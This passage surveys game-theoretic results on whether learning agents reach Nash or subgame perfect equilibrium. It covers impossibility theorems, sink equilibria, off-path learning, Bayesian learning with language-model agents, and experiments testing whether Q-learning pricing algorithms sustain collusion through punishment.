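*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled learning rules, in which the way a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs but may depend on their strategies. An agent trained only on its own reward is uncoupled unless the developer gives its training process access to everyone's payoffs.

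Their proof can use a game from Jordan with three players in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. The only Nash equilibrium has everyone choosing each action with probability 1/2. Now change Player 3's payoffs slightly, so that the only equilibrium has Player 1 choosing its first action with probability 0.52 and the others still at 1/2. Player 1's learning rule is uncoupled, so it doesn't depend on Player 3's payoffs and is the same in both games. If the rule works in the changed game, it must keep Player 1 at 0.52 when the others are at 1/2, so it also does this in the original game. The same argument applies to other small shifts and to the other players, so in the original game a player who drifts slightly from 1/2 does not move back while the others are at 1/2.

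The matrix that describes how small deviations from equilibrium evolve has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. The kind of convergence that Hart and Mas-Colell require is therefore impossible, because it needs every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. The theorem applies to smooth deterministic rules that respond only to current strategies, and it does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

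Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled rule may fail to reach Nash equilibrium even though it uses each player's own payoffs and everyone's strategies, which is exactly the information in Aumann and Brandenburger's easiest case. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium, so the players need some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it. The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games because a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

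In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium if one exists. But these players follow a search procedure, and its success is not evidence that ordinary training will also reach an equilibrium.

#### A game with a ring of equilibria

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that players ignore one another's payoffs. It uses a game with three actions per player whose Nash equilibria form a closed ring. The paper's convergence condition requires a quantity that falls steadily during play except at equilibria and is constant along the ring. Such a quantity would make play from the whole strategy space flow into an arbitrarily thin band around the ring. A theorem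 of topology rules this out because the ring has a hole and the strategy space does not, so no learning dynamics can meet the condition in this game.

They proved a related result for approximate equilibria in a set of games that is not negligibly small, provided that play stays still at every approximate equilibrium. In the earlier preprint, the failure applies to approximations of up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Neither theorem covers random rules.

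The ring depends on exact coincidences among payoffs. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it will converge. But this rule is useless as a model of learning, because it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

#### The cost of computing each step

Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable, even in two-player games, unless P = PPAD. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) recounts the work of Daskalakis, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and others that established this. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have solutions, but nobody knows a fast method for solving all of them, and few computer scientists expect one. Under the same assumption, agents whose learning steps are easy to compute cannot reach Nash equilibrium quickly in all games, because simulating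 them would solve the problem quickly. They might still reach it after an exponentially long time.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no rule whose steps are all easy to compute converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They confirmed that the steps of two families of convergent rules are too hard to compute, under standard assumptions. They also ruled out rules with an easily computed measure of progress, under an assumption about complexity classes. The general conjecture remains open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

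These are worst-case results, and a Nash equilibrium may be easy to find in a particular market or bargaining game. But they rule out the argument that agents will eventually find one in every game. A forecaster who relies on Nash equilibrium has to show that the game at hand is of a kind where agents do reach it.

### Forecasting play that keeps cycling

If play may not settle on one outcome, a forecast can give the set of outcomes among which play will keep moving. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes using such a set as the solution, defined by both the game and the learning rule. The set contains every state to which play can return if arbitrarily small nudges are allowed along the way. It can be hard to compute, and sink equilibria are a simpler approximation.

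A game's sink equilibria can be found from its preference graph, which has a point for every combination of pure actions. An arrow connects two points if they differ in only one player's action, and it leads to the one with the higher payoff for that player. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other by following arrows. A strict pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single point, and every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium.

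A sink equilibrium can exclude outcomes that occur in the Nash equilibrium. An example is Shapley's game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss or a tie scores 0. If Player 1 chooses rock and Player 2 chooses scissors, Player 2 gains by switching to paper. Player 1 then switches to scissors, Player 2 to rock, Player 1 to paper, Player 2 to scissors, and Player 1 back to rock. These six combinations form the only sink equilibrium, which excludes the three ties. In the unique Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability, so they tie a third of the time.

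In fictitious play, each player best responds to the other's past frequencies of play. The continuous-time version leads to a six-sided cycle from almost every starting point. Under the no-regret rules that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study, the players' average frequencies approach either this cycle or the Nash equilibrium. If play stayed on the six action combinations in the sink, the sink forecast would score 1 − 6/9 = 0.33 on Selten's measure.

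The forecast can also fail to exclude any outcome. In the rock-paper-scissors game with the copy, a player facing scissors gains by switching from scissors to the copy, so arrows lead to the dominated action. All sixteen combinations belong to one sink equilibrium, and the score is zero. Yet the replicator dynamic eliminates the copy whenever every action starts with a positive share. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, describe a smaller game with the same mismatch and suggest that a weaker notion of convergence would give sharper predictions.

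An attractor is a minimal set that draws in all play starting near it. Biggar and Shames showed that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one and that every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou later disproved the conjecture with games that have two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

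Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose "yes", and 0 otherwise. Starting from three noes, any one player gains by switching, and then nobody wants to move, so the arrows never lead to three yeses. But suppose all three raise their probability *w* of saying yes together. Under the replicator dynamic, *w* changes at the rate

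*w*(1 − *w*)(2*w* − 1)²

which is never negative. Play moves up to 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it continues to three yeses. The graph misses this route because it considers only one player's switch at a time, while learning agents adjust together.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition, pseudoconvexity, under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game give the attractors exactly. Roughly, in every block of two actions per player that has three of its four combinations inside the sink, the incentives must on balance pull play back towards the sink. A computer can check this condition quickly from the payoff table, and zero-sum games and Shapley's game both satisfy it. But for games with many players and a compact description, even basic questions about sink equilibria can be intractable.

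A sink equilibrium does not specify how often each combination occurs. *α-Rank*, a method for evaluating game-playing agents, computes frequencies by adding transition probabilities to a similar graph. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different venues, it predicts that they spend equal time at each venue and almost no time apart. This forecast applies to populations that occasionally switch between conventions. A single trained pair is likely to stay with the convention it learned, so predicting which one would still require knowing where training began.

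## Theory of learning in sequential games

When players move in turn, some actions matter only in situations that another player has to bring about. If that player stops bringing them about, learning in those situations stops too. Training can therefore stabilise behaviour on the path of play while leaving behaviour off the path as it was when learning there stopped.

### How often training reaches a situation

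Policy gradient methods are a large family of training algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected payoff *J*. In a game that ends after a limited number of moves, this direction is

∇*J*(θ) = Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) ∇π(*a* | *s*)

Here *d*(*s*) is how often play reaches situation *s* per game, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* there, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected payoff from that action. If play never reaches a situation, *d*(*s*) is zero, so the term is zero no matter how bad the policy's choice there is.

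In the threat game, let *p* be the probability that Threatener makes a threat. As before, Target gives in with probability *g*, and Threatener carries out a refused threat with probability *q*. Target's decision then has weight *p*, and Threatener's decision after a refusal has weight *p*(1 − *g*). Suppose that each decision has its own parameter, the log-odds of one action against the other. The log-odds of carrying out a refused threat change in proportion to

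−*p*(1 − *g*) *q*(1 − *q*)

and the log-odds of giving in change in proportion to

*p* *g*(1 − *g*)(10*q* − 5)

Threatener thus learns to drop refused threats only as fast as Target refuses them. As long as *q* is above one half, Target gains by giving in, and the more often it gives in, the fewer refusals Threatener has to learn from.

Suppose Threatener and Target learn at the same rate, Threatener always threatens, *q* starts at 0.8 and *g* starts at 0.5. By the time Target has learned to give in 90 percent of the time, *q* has fallen only to 0.77, and when Target gives in 99 percent of the time, *q* is still 0.73. With exact gradients *q* does eventually reach one half, but by then Target refuses only about one threat in 28,000. Reaching one half takes more than two thousand times as long as Target took to go from 50 to 90 percent, so most training runs would end before then. Under the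 replicator dynamic, applied to each decision in proportion to how often play reaches it, *q* stops falling at about 0.76 and never reaches one half.

If *q* starts at 0.6 instead, *g* rises only to about 0.61 under either rule before *q* drops below one half. Target then learns to refuse, so threats no longer benefit Threatener, who stops making them. Subgame perfection correctly predicts the path in this run but not in the other, although the two runs differ only in where training began.

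In *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995), Gale, Binmore and Samuelson studied how the outcome of the ultimatum game depends on how quickly proposers and responders learn. In a small version of the game, a proposer offers either 2 units out of 4 or 1. A responder who rejects the low offer loses 1 unit, but only when a proposer makes that offer. If responders reject low offers with probability *r*, a proposer earns 3(1 − *r*) on average from a low offer and 2 from a fair one, so fair offers are better when *r* is above 1/3. When enough responders start out rejecting low offers, proposers switch to fair ones before responders have learned to accept low ones. Gale and colleagues concluded that game theorists should not rely on subgame perfection alone to predict laboratory play of this game.

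### What exploration restores

Most training methods make agents explore by sometimes trying actions that currently look worse. If Target always refuses at least a share ε of threats, Threatener's decision after a refusal keeps a weight of at least *p*ε. *q* then keeps falling until it is below one half. At that point Target does better by refusing, and Threatener stops making threats except when it explores. Steady exploration has the same role as the mistakes in trembling-hand perfection.

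However, the pressure can be weak. Under the replicator rule with a learning rate of 0.01, each refusal lowers the log-odds of carrying out the threat by 0.01, so moving *q* from 0.76 to 0.5 takes about 115 refusals. A Target that explores 1 percent of the time must face about 11,500 threats to refuse that many times.

Developers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. Suppose that Target explores 10 percent of the time at first and that this rate shrinks by 0.1 percent per game. Target then makes only about 100 exploratory refusals in total, *q* stops just short of one half, and the threat keeps working. If Target instead explores with probability 1/*t* in game *t*, the number of refusals grows without limit, but reaching 115 takes roughly e¹¹⁴ games. Such a schedule can meet a theorem's requirement of endless exploration without having any practical effect.

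Some algorithms need far fewer visits. An agent that stores a value for each action learns that dropping is better once it has tried both replies to a refusal. But every algorithm needs some visits, and visits become rarer deeper in the tree. If reaching a situation takes three exploratory moves, each with probability 1 percent, play reaches it about once in a million games.

It also matters which player is noisy. In the small ultimatum game, suppose that a share ε of offers are low and that random drift pulls the rejection probability *r* towards one half at rate δ. Then *r* changes at the rate

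δ(1/2 − *r*) − ε*r*(1 − *r*)

and it can stay above 1/3 if δ is at least 4ε/3. Proposers then continue to make fair offers even though exploration never ends. Gale and colleagues argued that responders probably are the noisier side, given the payoffs in this game. Trained agents can drift for a different reason. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, pulls a table of log-odds towards even chances whether or not play visits the situation.

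### Where experienced players end up

*Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) studies learners who experiment only when it is worthwhile. The model has a large population of agents for each role in a game. Agents live for a random number of periods, meet random opponents and normally see how each of their own games ends. They know their own payoffs, start with a belief about opponents' play that rules nothing out, update it by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected lifetime payoff.

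Short-lived agents best respond to the beliefs they started with. Long-lived agents who care little about the future learn the path of play but not necessarily how opponents would respond to a deviation, so any self-confirming equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies could arise. Fudenberg and Levine's *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993) first showed that the steady states are Nash equilibria if agents are both long-lived and patient.

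Patience matters because experiments cost something now and pay off later. Suppose Target thinks there is a 60 percent chance that all Threateners carry out refused threats and a 40 percent chance that none do. Refusing once gives it an expected −6 instead of −5. If the threats turn out to be empty, it saves 5 in every later encounter. With a discount factor δ, the value of a payoff one encounter later relative to the same payoff now, the experiment is worthwhile when

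0.4 × 5δ/(1 − δ) > 1

which means when δ is above 1/3. A Target that was 90 percent sure that the threats were real would need δ above 8/9.

This is a reason to use self-confirming equilibrium to predict how some AI agents will behave. The argument for Nash equilibrium does not apply to a deployed agent with fixed parameters and no memory between games, because such an agent cannot carry what it learns from an experiment into later games. The argument could apply to an agent that keeps and consults records, if it values future encounters enough to experiment.

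Even patient agents need not reach the subgame perfect outcome. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, three players move in turn, and each can pass or drop. The first to drop ends the game and gets 1, while the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. Backward induction predicts that all pass. But in another stable outcome, Player 1 drops because Player 2 would also drop, and Player 2 would drop because it wrongly expects Player 3 to drop. Player 2 could discover its error by passing, but it gets to move so rarely that it would gain little from finding out.

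The error disappears if the players submit complete strategies and see one another's after each game. Player 2 then doesn't need to experiment to learn what Player 3 would do. Clark and colleagues prove that long-lived agents with this much information reach the backward-induction outcome in every game where players see all earlier moves, nobody moves twice along any path, and no player is indifferent between two endings. Subgame perfection is therefore a more reasonable forecast for agents that can inspect one another's policies than for agents that learn from records of play.

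#### Dominated actions as cheap experiments

Learning can also keep alive outcomes that iterated weak dominance and forward induction rule out. In another of Clark and colleagues' games, Player 1 stays out or enters in one of two ways. Player 2 sees that Player 1 has entered, but not how:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stay out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: enter, first way | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
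| Player 1: enter, second way | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

The first way of entering always loses 1, so staying out strictly dominates it. If Player 2 reasoned by forward induction, it would attribute any entry to the second way and choose left, so Player 1 would enter.

But an inexperienced Player 1 can use the dominated action to learn how Player 2 responds to entry. The other way of entering reveals the same information. If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 plays left with probability *l*, that other way has an expected payoff of 7*l* − 5, which is worse than the dominated action's −1 whenever *l* is below 4/7. A patient but pessimistic newcomer therefore experiments with the dominated action. Player 2 then mostly meets such entrants and plays right, the best response to them, so experienced members of Player 1's population stay out. Clark and colleagues prove that this outcome is stable for suitable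 starting beliefs.

A simpler failure needs no experiments and occurs even when players see one another's full strategies:

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: C | −10, 0 | −10, 1 |

Iterated weak dominance removes C, then Y, then B, and predicts A and X. Suppose instead that Player 1 always plays B because it expects Y. Player 2 does better with Y whenever it thinks C is more than twice as likely as A. If Player 2 initially thinks C is ten times as likely as A, it can see B a million times without learning anything about that ratio, so it may keep playing Y forever.

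These are existence results that depend on particular starting beliefs, and other beliefs could lead to the outcome that forward induction selects. Still, a forecaster who iteratively deletes dominated strategies needs some evidence that the agents have learned, or can work out, that their opponents do not use those strategies.

Agents who reason about one another's motives while they learn might supply that evidence. *Sophisticated reasoning, learning, and equilibrium in repeated games with imperfect feedback* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2024) considers impatient players who know the game and strongly believe in one another's rationality. If each player also gives positive probability to what it will actually observe from some date onwards, play converges to self-confirming equilibria whose supporting beliefs are consistent with this reasoning. The equilibrium may differ from period to period.

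In Battigalli and Bordoli's example, Player 1 stays out or enters, and after entering goes up or down. Player 2 sees the entry but afterwards learns only its own payoff, which is the same for up and down if Player 2 chose left. Player 2 can therefore keep choosing left, believing that Player 1 goes down, even though Player 1 always goes up. But entering and going down is worse for Player 1 than staying out. If Player 2 considers Player 1 rational, it infers that Player 1 will go up after entering, so it chooses right, and Player 1 stays out. In this model, the more precise prediction depends on the reasoning they assume, and experience alone would not have produced it.

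### Bayesian learners in repeated games

Players in a repeated game can try to learn each other's strategies for the whole game, including how those strategies respond to past play. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer assumed that players best respond to their beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and start with a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to every event that can happen under the strategies in use. The players' forecasts then become accurate along the path of play, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

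Even a small grain of truth, meaning a small initial probability on the opponent's true strategy, can be enough for an agent to learn to predict its opponent. For example, an agent might start by giving a 1 percent probability to the true strategy, which predicts every move correctly, and 99 percent to the hypothesis that each move is a fair coin toss. After ten rounds, it would give the true strategy a probability of about 91 percent.

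It is hard to ensure that players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that requiring players both to hold such beliefs and to best respond after every possible history often leads to a contradiction. The opponent is also a learner, and its best response to its own beliefs may fall outside the strategies that the first player can learn to predict. According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), Norman resolved much of this conflict in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) by requiring accurate forecasts and best responses only along the realised path of play.

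The conflict remains in what Norman calls MM\* games, which are roughly those in which every player would do worse by openly committing to any single action than by randomising. One example is matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, depending on whether their coins match. Randomising guarantees a player an average of 0, but an opponent who knows the player's action can hold them to −1. The prisoner's dilemma is not an MM\* game, because a player can guarantee no more by randomising than by openly defecting.

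#### Kang's extension to language models

Kang applies this line of work to language models. Such models produce their actions by random sampling, so Kang does not assume that they maximise expected payoff. Instead, an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and best responds to that hypothesis as if it were certain. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

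*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

compared with a best response to all its beliefs together, where *p*ₖ is the probability of hypothesis *k*. *D* is also the probability that two independent draws differ. It is 0.18 when the agent divides its belief 90 to 10 between two hypotheses, and about 0.02 when it divides it 99 to 1.

The convergence theorem for these agents rests on several assumptions:

- The game repeats without end, all players see all actions, and the game is not an MM\* game.
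- Each agent updates by Bayes' rule over a finite menu of opponent strategies that includes the true one.
- Along the realised path, each agent's beliefs come to rest on strategies that are equivalent to the true one for its own future payoffs.
- Each agent actually carries out the plan it selects.

Under these assumptions, play eventually becomes weakly close to Nash equilibrium. With probability 1, for any ε above zero, there is a date after which the distribution of future play is always within ε of the distribution under some ε-Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The distance measure gives most weight to the next few rounds.

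The theorem does not limit how long this takes or identify the equilibrium, which may change from one date to the next. It also does not determine how the agents would behave off the path of play. The distance between two strategy profiles is zero if they differ only after histories that never occur, so the nearby equilibrium may rely on punishments that the agents would not carry out. Kang's agents can be permanently wrong about such histories, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. If an outsider joined the game and deviated, the agents could therefore respond in a way that the nearby equilibrium does not predict.

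The menu assumption is also hard to check for independently built agents. Each agent's menu has to contain the strategy the opponent follows, including how the opponent learns from its own menu. Kang argues that language models behave approximately like Bayesian learners when they work from examples in a prompt, but that alone would not ensure that the menu contains the right strategy.

Kang also shows that a simpler rule, which predicts the opponent's next action and best responds to that prediction alone, leads to a Nash equilibrium of the single round. The rule does not in general sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

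#### The experiments with Qwen

To test these predictions, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five repeated games. These were the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two firms timed their promotions, one in which a helper supported a recipient who could work or shirk, and one in which a seller chose the quality of a product that a buyer could decline. Each run had at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 0.75 per round. Kang ran each condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

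Kang compared three procedures. The direct agent chose an action without reasoning first. The predict-then-act agent used the simpler rule. In the third, which Kang calls PS-BR, the model picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a list, and the agent then chose its own strategy by simulating play against the opponent's.

The first experiment counted an action pair as a hit if it belonged either to an equilibrium of the single round or to the path of a chosen cooperative equilibrium. All three procedures scored 100 percent in every game, except that the direct agent scored 0 in the quality game. This test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the four possible outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, counted as hits, so even a perfect hit rate scores only 0.5 on Selten's measure.

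In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative equilibrium and told the agent to expect the opponent to follow it. Only the actions on that equilibrium's path counted. PS-BR scored between 99.5 and 100 percent, and the other two procedures scored 0 in all five games. The third experiment kept this target but hid the payoffs, so the agents had to learn them from noisy observations. The table gives the percentage of rounds that followed the target:

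| Game | PS-BR, payoffs given | PS-BR, payoffs hidden | Predict-then-act, payoffs hidden | Direct, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 | 78.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5 | 72.7 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Promotions | 100 | 75.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5 | 79.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Product quality | 100 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The gap between the procedures is large and fits the theory. But the prompt had already settled which equilibrium to play, and PS-BR relied on simulated play for much of its planning, so the results do not show that the model would cooperate in this way unaided. Both players were also copies of one model with the same menu, which is the most favourable case for the menu assumption.

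The scores depend only on the actions the agents took. In the prisoner's dilemma, the target strategy responds to exploitation with three rounds of defection. If two agents cooperate throughout, their play does not show whether they would retaliate in this way, and an agent that cooperated unconditionally would have earned the same score. An experimenter could test this by forcing one agent to defect.

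### The folk theorem and what algorithms can learn

Repeated games have so many Nash equilibria that knowing that play converges to one does little to predict what the players will do. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and see all past actions, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The players follow a pattern of actions that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one deviates, the others punish that player for long enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

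The two charitable funds each get 40 if both spend globally and 30 if both spend locally. If only one spends locally, it gets 50 and the other gets 20. Each fund can therefore guarantee itself 30 by spending locally. The average payoffs from different patterns of play fill a four-sided region with corners at these four outcomes, and both funds get more than 30 in exactly half of its area. If the forecaster records average payoffs, the theorem therefore scores at most 0.5 on Selten's measure. It excludes results in which a fund gets less than it can guarantee itself, but allows nearly everything between full cooperation and none.

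Learning might have narrowed this range. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, show that for several common algorithms it need not. Their agents remember a fixed number of recent rounds and treat each possible memory as a situation. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and action *a*. After receiving a reward *R* and arriving in situation *s*′, it updates the entry it has just used:

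*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + γ[*R* + δ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here γ is the step size, which shrinks with each visit to the entry, and δ is the discount factor.

If players see all past actions and are patient enough, strict subgame perfect equilibria with finite memory can have payoffs arbitrarily close to any payoffs above the players' pure-strategy minmax values. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the agents' tables start close enough to the values of such an equilibrium and the step sizes are small enough, the highest-valued actions remain those of the equilibrium forever, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

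A similar theorem with a weaker conclusion holds for a family of methods that includes policy gradients and the replicator dynamic. These methods converge only to the set of strategies that match the equilibrium in the situations that play reaches. Unvisited situations again have zero weight, because strategies that differ only after histories with zero probability earn the same rewards. Learning therefore does not move the agents' punishments towards those of the equilibrium, although the threat of punishment is supposed to sustain cooperation.

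Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that agents stay at a collusive equilibrium if they start next to it, with tables that already contain its punishments. They do not prove that agents starting elsewhere would reach it, so their theorems do not establish their broader conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of learning by several agents. The same guarantee also covers competitive equilibria. For example, two funds that always spend locally are in a strict subgame perfect equilibrium, and Q-learners that start near it stay near it just as reliably.

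To predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, a forecaster would need to know each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that the relative sizes of these basins could indicate how likely each equilibrium is, but they leave the question open. Until someone measures the basins for a given algorithm and game, subgame perfection with finite memory is hardly more informative than the folk theorem. In games where players receive private signals about past actions, it is unclear whether standard concepts even describe the set of profiles that agents can learn, because some sequential equilibria require unlimited memory and some learnable profiles are not sequential equilibria.

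### When simple models overlook rare threats

Other learners first fit a model of how others behave and then best respond to it. Fitting methods usually penalise complexity to avoid overfitting, and *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) shows that this penalty can eliminate the punishments that the folk theorem depends on.

In one game, an endless line of players each decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player *k*, between 0 and 1, and the player gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Each player sees only the previous player's choice. Players are willing to cooperate if doing so raises the next player's probability of cooperating by at least *k*. Full cooperation is therefore possible in a Nash equilibrium where players always cooperate after cooperation and would cooperate with probability 1 − *k* after a defection.

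Spiegler's players form their beliefs by sorting situations into groups and predicting the average behaviour in each. They choose the grouping that minimises the mean squared prediction error plus a penalty *c* for each group. With a single value of *k*, there are only two situations, "my predecessor cooperated" and "my predecessor defected". Let *x* be the long-run share of cooperation. Merging the two situations saves *c* and adds *x*(1 − *x*)*k*² to the prediction error, so players keep them apart only if

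*x*(1 − *x*)*k*² ≥ *c*

If players merge them, they believe that their own action makes no difference, and they stop cooperating.

With *k* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.05, cooperation cannot exceed 5/6, because above that level defections are too rare for the model to include how players respond to them. With *k* = 0.4, no cooperation is possible. Cooperation is harder to sustain when it requires little sacrifice, because it then needs only a small difference in behaviour after a defection, which the fitting method can easily leave out.

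The limit becomes tighter when the cost varies between occasions, because the model then needs more groups. Spiegler proves that, for almost any set of costs, players cannot sustain cooperation at *m* different costs if 2*cm*³ is greater than 1. With *c* = 0.05, this rules out cooperation at three or more costs. The proof uses a slightly stronger version of the equilibrium, in which players assign every situation, including those that never occur, to the group that predicts it best.

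Spiegler's agents and those of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues thus call for different forecasts in similar games. Q-learners keep a separate entry for every remembered history, so they can retain a punishment they rarely use. Agents that compress their experience into a simple model may leave the punishment out of it, and cooperation then falls until defections are common enough for the model to capture them. Spiegler assumes an exact penalty and unlimited data, so the precise thresholds are unlikely to hold in real systems. A forecaster can still test the mechanism by checking whether an agent's predictions of its opponent differ after common and rare events, and whether that difference shrinks as the rare events become rarer.

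## Experiments with pricing algorithms

Simulated markets give the most direct test of off-path behaviour. An experimenter can train two pricing algorithms against each other, switch off learning, and look up what each would charge after any history, including histories that never occurred. A price cut here corresponds to a refusal in the threat game. Two sellers may keep their prices high because each has learned that the other would make undercutting unprofitable, or because neither has learned what undercutting would earn. High prices are a Nash equilibrium only if undercutting would be unprofitable.

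### The forced-deviation test

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the experiment on which most later work builds. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, seller *i* sells

*q*ᵢ = e^(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

and earns (*p*ᵢ − 1)*q*ᵢ. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both charge about 1.47. They would maximise their joint profit by charging about 1.93.

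In each period, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. Each seller is a Q-learning algorithm whose memory is limited to the two prices from the previous period, so its table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The algorithms choose prices at random at first and then explore less over time. In the main experiment, random choice alone visits each entry about 20 times on average. Training ends once each seller's highest-valued price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

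Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such sessions and measured the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. It averaged 0.85. To find out what kept prices high, they used a forced deviation:

1. Train the two algorithms until their strategies stop changing.
2. Freeze the strategies and start from the prices on which the sellers have settled.
3. Override one seller for one period and make it charge the price that earns the most in that period against the rival's current price.
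4. Return control to that seller's own strategy and record both prices.
5. Compare the seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. If one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises by 0.032 to 0.355. If both then charge 1.55 in the next period, each earns 0.254, a loss of 0.066 after discounting. One period of low prices therefore costs the seller that deviated about twice what it gained from the cut.

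The simulated sellers behaved much like this. After a cut, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. After a small cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which they thought would not happen if the system were just returning to its resting point. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than the competitive profit.

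They then checked whether each strategy was a best response to the other. In the situations that play reached, both strategies were best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average shortfall from a best response was 0.2 percent of profit. Across all 225 situations, the strategies were very rarely best responses, although the average shortfall was still below 2 percent. Taken at face value, these results support Nash equilibrium in about half of the sessions and subgame perfection in almost none. The share of sessions that reached a Nash equilibrium was 67 percent when prices settled at constant levels, but only 2.5 percent when they cycled over three or more periods. It was below 10 percent when a seller entered and left the market at random.

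### Passing the test without an equilibrium

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that the same pattern of price cut, response and return can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. The simpler market in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) helps illustrate how. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, and 60 buyers will each pay up to 4 for it. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers, and sellers with equal prices share them. If both charge 4, each earns 120.

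Suppose seller A always charges 4. Seller B also charges 4, except that it charges 3 for one period after A has undercut it. An experimenter forces A to charge 3 once, which earns A 180. In the next period B charges 3 while A returns to 4 and sells nothing. Both then charge 4 again. A has earned 180 over the two periods instead of 240, so the cut appears unprofitable. But A could do much better by charging 3 whenever B charges 4 and 2 whenever B charges 3, which would earn it 180 and 120 in turn. The test misses this because A goes back to its own strategy after the forced cut, and that strategy responds badly to B's lower price.

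den Boer and colleagues concluded that a proper test must consider every deviation by one seller. They checked them all for a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list.

### An audit of frozen strategies

The calculation is still possible with 15 prices, because a frozen rival is a fixed environment with 225 situations. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later situations, finds the most profitable strategy against the rival without listing every alternative. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) made this calculation for 1,024 pairs of Q-learners they had trained in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

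They first reproduced the earlier findings. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, their pairs' prices averaged 0.67. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent.

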